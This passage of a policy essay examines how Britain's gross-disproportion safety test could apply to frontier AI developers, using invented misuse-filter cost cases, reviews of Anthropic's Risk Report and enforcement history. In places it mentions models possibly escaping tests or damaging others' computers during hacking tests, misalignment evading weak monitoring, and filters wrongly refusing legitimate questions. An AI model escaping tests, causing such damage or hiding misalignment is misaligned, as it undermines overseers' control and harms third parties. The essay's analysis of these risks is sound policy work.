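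The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, promised to define gross disproportion in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of the year while keeping the same level of protection. A definition might help, because the document itself described the test backwards, saying that firms must reduce a risk provided that the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost. Wangmo reported that by the end of September the government's promised clarification of nuclear risk definitions was more than 90 days late.

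Because the recommendation would amend the 1974 Act's test, 39 Essex Chambers expects it could affect every high-hazard industry. If courts read "proportionate" as a disproportion factor near 1, British law would be close to the Hand formula, and the store in the earlier example could go without sprinklers. Anyone borrowing the duty for AI would need to say whether they meant the current test or the amended one.

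### A model that inspects welds

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) examines when a firm could reasonably use an image-recognition model in place of a human inspector. The researchers trained the model to find defects in radiographs, the X-ray pictures that inspectors use to check welds in pipelines and pressure vessels. Three of the paper's five authors list HSE as an affiliation.

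In a test on 246 radiographs, the model detected all 60 welds with lack of penetration, where the metal has not filled the joint. It missed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 welds with porosity (small gas pockets), classifying them as sound. It also wrongly classified 5 of 77 sound welds as defective.

The researchers compared three strategies. An inspector could check every image at £350 each, the model could decide alone, or a hybrid could send an image to an inspector only when the model suspected a crack or lack of penetration. They gave each repair a price and let the cost of a failed weld vary, from about £50,000 for a typical leak to several times that for a rupture. They also assumed that the inspector never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic but sets the model the hardest comparison. The expected cost per radiograph, including repairs and failures, came out as follows, with the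 cheapest strategy in bold:

| True state of the weld | Inspector checks everything | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | **£44** |
| Cracked | **£1,350** | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | **£850** | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | **£3,350** | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The model missed none of the 60 welds in the last row, but that doesn't prove it never will. The researchers' statistical method gives about a 1 in 64 chance of a miss. At an average of nearly £100,000 per failure, this adds about £1,500 to the cost of each weld.

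Nobody knows beforehand which welds are defective, so the best strategy depends on how many are. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

Di Francesco and colleagues also calculated what further testing of the model would be worth. In a project with 100 radiographs that all show lack of penetration, the firm should pay at most £5,107 for further testing, because it could reveal that a different strategy is better. For sound welds, the firm should pay almost nothing, since no plausible result would change its choice. Di Francesco and colleagues treat the model's risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth.

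Despite its title, the study applies no disproportion factor. It adds up expected costs and picks the lowest total, as the Hand formula does. The difference could decide the case. Suppose a project has 1,000 welds, of which 900 are sound and 100 have defects, split equally among the three kinds. On the study's figures, the hybrid would cost about £391,000 and a full inspection £500,000, so the study's method favours the hybrid. But about £180,000 of the hybrid's cost is the expected cost of failures from the roughly seven defective welds the model would pass as sound. Having an inspector check every image would prevent those failures for about £290,000 more in inspections and repairs.

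The extra cost is 1.6 times the benefit, so even HSE's lowest factor of 2 would require the firm to inspect every weld. The firm might not have to if inspectors sometimes miss defects too, or if much of the failure cost is damage to equipment, since the factor applies only to the risk to people.

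## Applying the test to frontier model safeguards

The weld study had 246 test radiographs and a price for every repair. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard to a frontier model would have far less information, but the law would require it to make the same comparison. The case below is invented, but its value for a life and its disproportion factor are close to HSE's.

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that could help someone spread a dangerous pathogen. The developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody will use the model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. It could add a misuse filter, a smaller model that checks each conversation and blocks the dangerous ones. The filter would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000.

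That is a fall of 0.0008 a year, so the filter would prevent an average of 0.8 deaths a year. At £2 million a life this is worth £1.6 million a year, and with a factor of 10 the developer has to spend up to £16 million a year on it. The law would require another safeguard that removed the remaining risk, an average of 0.2 deaths a year, only if it cost no more than £4 million a year.

The developer has mostly guessed the starting chance, though. If the filter always removes 80% of the risk, the spending limit moves in step with the guess:

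| Yearly chance without the filter | With the filter | Average deaths prevented a year | Spending limit at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.08 | £1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.8 | £16 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 8 | £160 million |

In all three rows, the developer has to install a £1 million filter and can leave out a £200 million one, so the guess matters only for prices in between. A filter that processed a billion requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each and five cents per million tokens, would cost about £14 million a year to run, just under the limit in the middle row.

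HSE's upper limits on risk would apply before any of this arithmetic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how other industries set limits on risk. It cites a survey which found that Britain treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a 1,000-death accident as unacceptable in the transport of dangerous substances. Even with its filter, the invented model would be at twice that level. If lawmakers applied the same limit to AI, the developer would have to find more safeguards or withdraw the model, whatever the cost.

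### Probabilities that nobody has measured

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work shows how hard it is to replace the guess with a measurement. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models without misuse filters, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

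Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

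The amount the developer would have to spend varies widely across that range. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that beginners carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also, though this is a bold assumption, that a model multiplies this chance by the same factor as it multiplied success in the laboratory. If that factor is 1.42, the developer would have to spend up to £3.4 million a year on a filter that removed 80% of the added risk. If it is 2.62, the developer would have to spend up to £13 million a year. If it is 0.74, the model would make attacks less likely, and the developer could leave the filter out.

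The trial is also weak evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because specialised biology models have since improved and people are getting better at using AI.

A developer can't use this uncertainty as an excuse. A developer that had never tried to estimate its model's risk would be in much the same position as the National Coal Board in *Edwards*. The duty could also require the developer to find out more about the risk. If a £3 million trial might move the spending limit from £1.6 million to £160 million, running it is probably reasonably practicable.

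Koessler and colleagues suggest making estimates less arbitrary by breaking a biological attack into steps, such as acquiring the pathogen and releasing it, and asking separate assessors how much the model helps with each. No single assessor would then control the final figure, which matters because a company has a strong incentive to estimate low. They still think estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. Data on past incidents is scarce, and knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. They want companies to base most decisions on capability thresholds, meaning test results that trigger extra safeguards, and to use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

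That would help with the hypothetical filter, because a developer can test whether its model gives useful answers about a pathogen far more easily than it can estimate how many people will try to spread one.

### Losses too large for the scales

Some feared harms from AI are much larger than 1,000 deaths. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm "would appear to be infinite". The paper argues that the ALARP principle eases this problem because it lets a company deploy a system once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

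The formula doesn't support this. If the loss is infinite, no cost can be disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to go on adding precautions forever.

Putting a finite price on human extinction helps little. Eight billion lives at £2 million each come to £16 quadrillion. With a factor of 10, a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth up to £160 million a year, and one that cut it by one in a trillion would be worth up to £160,000. Nobody can tell those two reductions apart, so a developer or a prosecutor could get almost any answer they wanted.

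HSE's limits for individuals don't help either. A one in a million yearly chance of killing everyone gives each person a one in a million yearly risk of death, which HSE would call broadly acceptable if it came from a factory.

The test compares one precaution with the risk it removes. OpenAI wouldn't have needed to put a price on human extinction to see that it should monitor its models during hacking tests. The chance that the models would damage someone else's computers was reason enough. Many precautions against the worst outcomes also reduce smaller and more likely harms, and a developer can often justify them on those grounds alone.

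British law also excludes trivial or fanciful risks, the test the Court of Appeal used in *EGS*. After July 2026, a court could hardly dismiss as fanciful the risk that a model might escape from a test, but it might still dismiss the risk of human extinction. When the possible loss is enormous and its probability is unknown, the formula can't settle whether an activity should go ahead, so legislators would have to decide.

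### Whose costs count

Lord Justice Asquith weighed risk against the burden on the mine owner, but much of the burden of a misuse filter falls on the people it wrongly refuses.

Suppose that 1% of the invented developer's billion daily requests are about biology, and that the filter wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of these. That would be 10,000 wrong refusals a day, or 3.65 million a year. If each wastes £2 of somebody's time, the refusals cost £7.3 million a year. Adding the £14 million cost of running the filter brings the total to about £21 million, which is over the £16 million limit.

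Under HSE's present approach the developer would still have to install the filter. HSE's checklist for cost-benefit analysis counts costs to the duty-holder but not to the public. The developer could probably count the subscriptions it lost when annoyed customers left, but not the time lost by those who stayed. Under the nuclear taskforce's proposed test, which also considers whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity, the developer might not have to install the filter.

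Leaving out the burdens on other people is easier to defend for a factory than for a model that hundreds of millions of people use. A firm would surely exaggerate those burdens, which is the usual argument for leaving them out, but some refusals cause the kind of harm a safety duty is supposed to prevent, for example when a filter blocks a nurse's question about a poisoned child.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a similar problem with robotaxis in San Francisco. Some stopped in the road when they couldn't handle a situation. This made a crash less likely but got in the way of firefighters and ambulances, and the fire department reported 74 cases of interference.

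Harm of this kind should count as risk in the test, because a precaution that creates one danger while removing another removes less risk overall. If wrong refusals caused an average of 0.1 deaths a year, the hypothetical filter would save 0.7 lives instead of 0.8, and the limit would fall to £14 million, exactly what the filter costs to run.

Delay can cost far more than a filter. Suppose that three more months of testing would cost the developer £300 million in profit. At £2 million a life and a factor of 10, the law would require the delay only if it prevented an average of 15 deaths, which would mean cutting the chance of the 1,000-death attack by 1.5 percentage points. That is 15 times the yearly risk in the middle row of the table. Under this formula, a developer will hardly ever have to postpone a release unless the risk is very high or some of the profit would arrive later anyway.

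Developers sometimes slow down by choice. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents. This shows that some delay is possible, but not that the duty would have required it.

The benefits of a new model are even harder to price than a delay. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators estimated the benefits of an industry from companies' revenue. They doubt this would work for AI, because a scientific advance that a model makes possible may never add to its developer's revenue.

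### No settled good practice

Most British firms can follow established good practice instead of doing the test's arithmetic themselves, but frontier AI developers have very little established practice to follow. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers in other industries can derive their safety requirements from recognised standards, and that frontier AI has no equivalent. According to Cotra, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about the danger are too vague to verify.

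The companies do publish safety frameworks. In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic received the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

The companies scored especially poorly on defining their tolerance for risk, which the gross disproportion test needs most. All 12 scored below 25%, and none stated how much risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be before the company stopped. No company set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for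 attempts to get around them.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, and a company may do more in practice than it promises. They also applied their own criteria and had to make many subjective judgments. But a regulator trying to find good practice in these documents would face the same vagueness.

The frameworks might still give a regulator somewhere to start. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If one developer already has outsiders check its risk estimates, another can hardly argue that this is impracticable. Doing as little as its competitors wouldn't by itself protect a developer, as EGS found. *Baker* wouldn't help much either, because there is no official guidance yet on most of these questions.

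Koopman and Widen raise a deeper objection to ALARP in an appendix on a British defence standard. They think the principle may be too strict for a new technology, because it demands further precautions even when most people would already consider the risk reasonable. They think it may also be too lax, because a firm that has done everything practicable could argue that it has met its duty even if the technology is still not acceptably safe.

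The complaint that the test is too lax is more serious for frontier models. A developer could release an open-weight model with the best safeguards available, see someone strip them out within a week, and argue that nothing better was practicable. But the developer could have kept the model on its own computers, and a court should treat that as a precaution like any other. An upper limit on risk would also help, but someone would first have to set one for AI.

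### Rivals without the filter

A developer could also argue that its filter achieves little when attackers can use another company's model. Suppose a rival sells an equally capable model with no filter, and half of the would-be attackers would switch to it. The hypothetical filter would then prevent 0.4 deaths a year, and the spending limit would fall to £8 million, well below the £14 million the filter costs to run.

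The rival can make the same argument, so neither company installs a filter. Each company's refusal is reasonable only because the other refuses. If both installed one, and the rival's model was just as dangerous, the two filters would cost £28 million and prevent 1.6 deaths a year, which is worth up to £32 million at a factor of 10.

Some developers have already allowed themselves to reason this way. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let each company judge its safeguards partly by what its competitors do. Under Anthropic's framework, which has since been revised, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risks they expect from their rivals' models, each may behave recklessly because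 it expects the others to.

Lawmakers could tell courts to judge each developer as if its competitors had taken the same precaution. Safety law already works roughly like this. A builder can't justify leaving off guardrails by arguing that the customer would otherwise hire a cheaper firm that never fits them. The rule is fair because the cheaper firm has the same duty.

The assumption stops being fair when the rival is out of the law's reach. If an attacker can download an equally capable open-weight model from abroad, the filter prevents fewer deaths, and ignoring that would make the developer pay for protection that nobody receives. The comparison has to be with a model of similar ability, though, because a filter on the most capable model still stops people from using abilities that the free models lack.

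### What a developer could prove

Section 40 of the British Act would put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer could prove the cost of the hypothetical filter from its bills, but proving how much risk the filter removes would be much harder. Any doubt would count against the developer, as it did against the Coal Board.

High-risk industries prepare for this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry has used them since 1965. Feakins and colleagues think most proposals for frontier AI safety cases begin too late. The proposals rely mainly on the developer testing a finished model and finding no serious problem, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout its design. A developer relying on section 40 would need records of the decisions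 it made during development, such as why it left certain biology papers in the training data.

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in making a public argument of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends a series of claims about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer didn't intend. Most of the claims are expressed in words rather than numbers. For example, the report calls severe misalignment that the company has failed to notice "very unlikely", and says safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. A court would have to decide what numbers those words stand for before using them in the formula.

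METR reviewed this part of the document in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

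Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

These findings would give a court mixed evidence. A low risk helps the developer because it reduces the benefit of any further precaution. But under section 40 the court would also consider whether the developer could reasonably have done more, and a company with weak monitoring might lose on that point even if a catastrophe was unlikely. A defence based on what a model can't do would also no longer hold for the next, more capable model.

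METR found similar problems when it examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's February document, concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to private information when it reviewed the August document. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

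According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic had seen the evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it.

An English judge can hear trade secrets in private, so a developer could still use them in its defence. But other developers wouldn't learn from that evidence which precautions had been good enough. Cotra argues that companies mostly learn how their competitors handle safety from what those competitors publish, because sharing this information privately is legally and socially difficult. If every important case depended on sealed evidence, good practice would develop very slowly.

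### Three ways to make the test usable

Lawmakers who wanted to keep a general duty could make it easier to apply to frontier models by setting a fixed limit on risk, agreeing a list of good practice or raising the disproportion factor. The invented developer would fare quite differently under each:

| Change | What the developer would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a 1,000-death attack | Install the filter and then halve the remaining risk, or withdraw the model | Someone has to estimate the risk reliably |
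| An agreed list of good practice | Install the filter if it is on the list, whatever the estimated risk | The list goes out of date and may leave things out |
| A disproportion factor of 100 | Spend up to £160 million a year on the filter | The factor multiplies a guess |

**A fixed limit** is the only one of the three that can stop a model when no practicable safeguard is good enough, so it addresses the complaint that ALARP is too lax. It also prevents a developer from deciding how much risk is acceptable after seeing its own results. But it depends on an accurate risk estimate, and a developer just over the limit has a strong incentive to find a lower one.

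Lawmakers would also have to decide what the limit covers. If ten developers each stayed just within 1 in 10,000, the combined yearly chance of an attack would be about 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues note that American regulators replaced separate limits for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches with a single limit for all three. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance that different countries and industries call acceptable ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

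The EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and to ensure that the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical limit. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised the Commission's draft, which required makers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They thought this would be unworkable if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which took account of reasonableness and weighed costs against benefits, much as the British test does. They also argued that regulators and the people affected should have a say in what counts as acceptable.

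In a 2024 article, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt objected that the Act oversimplifies trust by treating an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Their objection applies to any limit that experts set privately, however precise. Koessler and colleagues similarly think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

An agreed list of safeguards would spare the developer the whole calculation. It might require a misuse filter for dangerous biology, tests by outsiders who try to get around the filter, monitoring of the developer's own experiments, and a record of every serious failure. An inspector could check each of these without estimating the chance of an attack. The list would also remove the argument about rivals, because every developer under the same law would need the same filter.

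The list would have to change often, because a filter that works on one generation of models might be useless on the next. Developers would have little reason to look beyond the list unless the general duty still applied to everything else. Most British codes of practice record what an industry already knows how to do, but regulators would be writing this list while developers were still finding out which safeguards work.

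HSE's usual maximum factor of 10 suits factories and power stations, where engineers can estimate most risks from long experience. A factor of 100 would protect the public if the developer had underestimated the danger. In the invented case, applying it to the middle estimate would give a limit of £160 million, the same as a factor of 10 would give if the real chance were 1 in 100.

It would not narrow the uncertainty, though. The limits in the first table would run from £16 million to £1.6 billion instead of £1.6 million to £160 million, and a developer could cancel the increase by dividing its risk estimate by ten. If lawmakers applied the factor to ordinary harms too, it could force a small software firm to spend £100 to prevent £1 of expected injury.

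The list would probably decide most everyday cases, and the formula would settle arguments about precautions that aren't on it. A fixed limit would matter less often, mainly when a developer was deciding whether to release a model. It would need a rule for estimates that nobody can defend, for instance that outsiders make the estimate and the developer has to act on the higher end of their range. In the invented case, if the outsiders' range ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the developer would have to treat the risk as 1 in 100 until it had evidence that the risk was lower. Even with the filter, the chance of an attack would then be 1 in 500, 20 times the limit, so the developer could not release the model.

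## Whether a broad duty can be enforced

A developer with a model that far over the limit might release it anyway, or argue that the law was too vague to forbid the release. Critics of general duties expect both, because they say courts can't apply words as loose as "reasonably practicable" consistently and regulators seldom check compliance. Britain has enforced its general duty for half a century, so there is a record to test these criticisms against.

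### British workplace deaths since 1974

In 1974, 651 employees died in accidents at work, according to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive turns 50* (2025). HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) reports 126 deaths in the year to March 2026, or 0.37 for every 100,000 workers. That is the lowest number on record outside the pandemic years. The comparison understates the improvement because the 1974 figure leaves out the self-employed, who accounted for about a third of the latest deaths (HSE, 2026).

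It is much less clear how much of this the Act achieved. The TUC, the federation of British unions, estimates that there have been at least 14,000 fewer deaths since 1974. It assumed that 600 people would otherwise have died every year, and added up the differences between 600 and each year's actual total. But deaths had already fallen by about a third in the decade before the Robens report, and would presumably have kept falling to some extent under the old law.

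Britain also lost much of its most dangerous work. In the late 1960s, around 150 workers a year died in mining and quarrying, roughly as many as died in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. HSE's *Trends and context to rates of workplace injury*, which the regulator commissioned from Warwick University, found that changes in occupations "largely" drove the fall in injury rates. The rate of reported non-fatal injuries fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003. The shift away from manual jobs alone would have cut the rate by about 20%, which is some 60% of the improvement.

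*What difference did Robens make?* (Spence, 2022), by HSE's former chief statistician, is the best attempt to separate these causes. Spence found that the rate of fatal injuries fell by an average of 4.8% a year between 1974 and 2019/20, compared with 3.5% a year in the 1960s. Over roughly the same decades, it fell by 4.2% to 4.7% a year in Canada, Japan, France, Poland and Spain, so Britain did only slightly better than countries that never had a Robens report. Britain's record on non-fatal injuries was stronger. They fell by 4% a year from 1986/87, faster than in France (2.4%) and Spain (2%) but slower than in Germany (4.4%).

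Spence concluded that the new system deserved part of the credit, especially for non-fatal injuries. He assumed, without examining their laws, that none of the other countries had a system like Britain's. But a 1989 European directive required every member state to put a broad safety duty on employers, so France and Spain are poor examples of countries without one. The United States, which relies mainly on detailed standards, improved more slowly than Britain on both measures, though its series for deaths starts only in 1992. None of this proves that a general duty works better than detailed rules, but these figures are evidence against the charge that it is too vague to protect anyone.

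The record is much worse for slow harms. The rate of work-related stress, depression and anxiety rose by 131% between 1990 and 2019/20, though some of the rise may be because people are more willing to report it. HSE also estimates that past exposure to hazards such as dust and chemicals still causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, a hundred times the number caused by accidents.

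A general duty seems to work best when the harm is sudden and its source is clear. A wrong dose in a hospital letter is fairly close to that. A teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot is more like stress at work, which has many causes and no obvious accident to investigate.

### Inspectors, notices and prosecutions

HSE completed 246 prosecutions in the year to March 2025 and won convictions in 96% of them, according to its *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025). Courts imposed just over £33 million in fines, or about £140,000 per conviction. At its annual meeting in July 2026, HSE reported 250 prosecutions, £34.5 million in fines and a conviction rate of 88%, according to the law firm Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026).

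Courts evidently don't find the law too vague to apply. The figures make the general duty look somewhat easier to enforce than it is, because HSE chooses which cases to bring, section 40 puts the burden of proof on the defendant, and some of the prosecutions concern specific regulations. Most enforcement never reaches court. Inspectors issued over 4,400 notices in 2024/25, about 18 for every prosecution. A notice greatly reduces the problem of vagueness, because the inspector tells a firm what is wrong and gives it a chance to fix it before it faces prosecution.

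The criticism that enforcement is weak is better founded. HSE carried out about 13,200 inspections that year, down from 20,200 a decade earlier, as O'Neill (2026) pointed out in *HSE is broke*, published in the campaigning magazine Hazards. He blames funding cuts, governments that wanted less regulation and a management that has gone along with them. Inspections recovered to 14,927 in 2025/26, according to HSE (2026). But the safety charity RoSPA's *50 years of the Health and Safety at Work Act* cites estimates that an inspector visits the average workplace once every 14 years.

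The number of inspectors has fallen too. In December 2025 Timms, a minister, told Parliament that HSE had the equivalent of 899 full-time inspectors, 666 of them in front-line work (*Health and Safety Executive*, 2025). In an earlier article, O'Neill put the total at 1,651 in 2003, though he may have counted differently.

The shortage of inspectors affects detailed rules too, since a rule would go unenforced in a workplace that nobody visits for 14 years. But it affects general duties more, because inspectors need longer to establish a breach of a general duty than a breach of a rule.

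How much this matters for AI depends on who holds the duty. HSE's 666 front-line inspectors carried out about 20 inspections each. If a duty covered only the ten or so largest frontier developers, a team of 30 could assign three inspectors to each of them year-round. If it covered every hospital, warehouse and software firm that uses a model, no plausible number of AI inspectors would be enough, and regulators who already visit those places would have to do the work. Many firms would then be inspected about as often as HSE inspects them now.

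### The European Commission's challenge

In 2005, by contrast, the European Commission challenged the British test as too lenient. The 1989 directive says that employers must ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and it allows governments to limit employers' responsibility only for events that were unforeseeable, or so exceptional that nobody could have avoided their consequences. The Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave British employers a much wider excuse, letting them escape responsibility by proving that a precaution would have cost too much.

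The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case, C-127/05, in June 2007. Its *Judgment of the Court* (2007) rejected the idea that the directive made employers liable without fault. The Commission also lost because it had never properly explained what its stricter duty would require of an employer, beyond liability after an accident. According to the passage in the Global Health and Human Rights Database, it had therefore "not established in what way the disputed clause" broke the directive. The chair of Britain's Health and Safety Commission welcomed the result in HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007).

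The court found only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, so the ruling is narrower than British officials might have liked. It still matters for anyone drafting an AI duty, because the Commission could not say what an employer would have to do differently under an absolute duty to keep people safe, even though such a duty sounds firmer than the British one. A developer told to ensure that its model never causes harm would also struggle to know what to do differently.

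### SeaWorld and dangers that are part of the work

American courts have argued about a different limit. In February 2010 a killer whale called Tilikum seized his trainer, Dawn Brancheau, at SeaWorld in Orlando, Florida, and pulled her into the pool, where she died. He had already been involved in another trainer's death. OSHA cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause for exposing its trainers to a recognised hazard. The agency wanted trainers to stay behind a barrier or at a safe distance during shows.

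SeaWorld appealed. Its lawyer, Eugene Scalia, argued that the clause could not make a company change "the very product it offers the public", as Insurance Journal (2014) reported. He said the clause did not cover trainers' contact with whales, just as it did not ban tackling in American football or set speed limits for motor racing.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against SeaWorld in April 2014. In their majority and dissenting opinions, Rogers and Kavanaugh (2014) disagreed about what the company was selling. Judge Rogers thought the shows could go on with trainers further from the whales. SeaWorld's precautions with Tilikum showed that it knew he was dangerous, and it had already taken trainers out of the water after the death.

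Judge Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, thought the show consisted of close contact with whales. Seyfarth's *DC Circuit Denies Review of OSHA Citation Against SeaWorld* (2014) quotes him asking who should decide that a risk is too great "even for eager and willing participants". In his view, Congress had not given that decision to the Labor Department.

In July 2025 the department adopted his view when OSHA proposed a rule exempting from the clause dangers inseparable from certain kinds of work, if removing the danger would fundamentally change the activity. The employer would still have to make reasonable efforts to control the danger in ways that left the activity intact. The proposal listed live entertainment, work with animals, professional sport, motor racing, combat training and some journalism. Several states objected. The clause contains no exception for dangerous professions,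 and under the proposal the people most exposed to such dangers would lose the only federal safety rule that covers many of them. OSHA had not made the rule final by the end of 2025.

AI is not on the list, but a frontier developer could borrow the reasoning. Skill at finding security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so the developer might argue that a general-purpose model without dangerous abilities is a different product, just as SeaWorld argued that a whale show without contact is. A company that publishes open-weight models has an even stronger argument, because the model's openness is what lets people remove the safeguards.

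The argument is weak in most cases, for much the same reason it failed for SeaWorld. A misuse filter leaves a model able to do nearly everything its customers want. OpenAI could have monitored its hacking tests in July 2026 without changing what they were. Kavanaugh's argument about consent applies even less well to AI. Whale trainers choose their profession and know the animals, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and a patient doesn't agree to take a wrong dose.

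British law has no exception for inherent danger. If a firm can't remove a danger without abandoning the activity, removing it may not be reasonably practicable, but the firm has to prove this, and it has to stop if the risk is above HSE's upper limit. American lawmakers who copied their own clause for AI would need to expressly exclude the inherent-danger argument or define it tightly. Otherwise a court would probably hear it in the first serious case.

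### What happened when Britain moved the duty online

The UK's Online Safety Act is the closest thing to an experiment in applying the workplace duty to another field. The government's white paper of April 2019, which drew on the Carnegie UK proposal, promised that internet companies would owe their users a single duty of care. The draft bill of May 2021 replaced this with separate duties over illegal content, material harmful to children and, for the largest services, material that was legal but harmful to adults.

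The last of these drew the most opposition. Critics inside and outside Parliament said it would lead companies to delete lawful speech, and the government dropped it in November 2022. The Act, which became law in October 2023, also requires companies to consider freedom of expression and privacy. Factory owners do not have to weigh these interests when they fit guards to machines.

Ofcom then had to write codes of practice for duties that were already much more specific than those in the white paper. Its first codes, on illegal content, came out in December 2024 with more than 40 measures, and it could enforce the duties from March 2025, nearly six years after the white paper. Parliament caused much of the delay, but proposing a broad duty did not lead to quick enforcement. A company that adopts the measures in a code counts as complying with the corresponding duty. If its own risk assessment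 reveals a danger that the code doesn't mention, it can point to the code, whereas a factory owner would still have to deal with the danger under the 1974 Act. Keeping a general duty in force alongside the codes would close that gap.

The risk assessments were meant to keep part of the original idea by making each company examine its own service. When Ofcom reviewed the first year's assessments, it found that some companies had rated their risks lower than their evidence seemed to justify. Companies have an incentive to do this because a higher rating would bring more obligations. Still, a written assessment gives a regulator something to challenge, and Ofcom can demand a better one.

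Part of the trouble with the online duty was specific to speech. People disagree about whether a post is harmful, and removing it limits what its author can say, whereas few people dispute that a patient should get the right dose. A general duty limited to death, injury and serious damage would avoid most of the argument that broke up the online duty. Some would remain, because companion chatbots cause harm through conversation, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all may fail the person who most needs to talk.

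### A regulator that knows less than the firms

A frontier developer's staff will nearly always know more about its models than an inspector does. Regulators of chemical plants and offshore oil platforms often face the same problem, and they deal with it by making the firm explain itself. The operator of a high-hazard site writes a safety report, and HSE's specialists look for gaps in it. HSE finished 158 of the 186 assessments due in 2025/26 on time. The specialists need to know enough to ask why a valve has no backup and to recognise a poor answer, but they don't need to be able to design the plant.

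An AI regulator could work in the same way, with the developer submitting a safety case before a major release. It would still need skilled staff, who are expensive in this field. HSE already covers £126 million of its £310 million annual costs from sources other than its government grant, including fees from the firms it regulates. Ten developers could easily pay for a strong team, although the fees would have to be fixed so that the regulator's income didn't depend on pleasing them. Britain also has an AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, but it relies on developers' cooperation. A duty would have to come with a right of access, so that developers couldn't choose which evidence to show.

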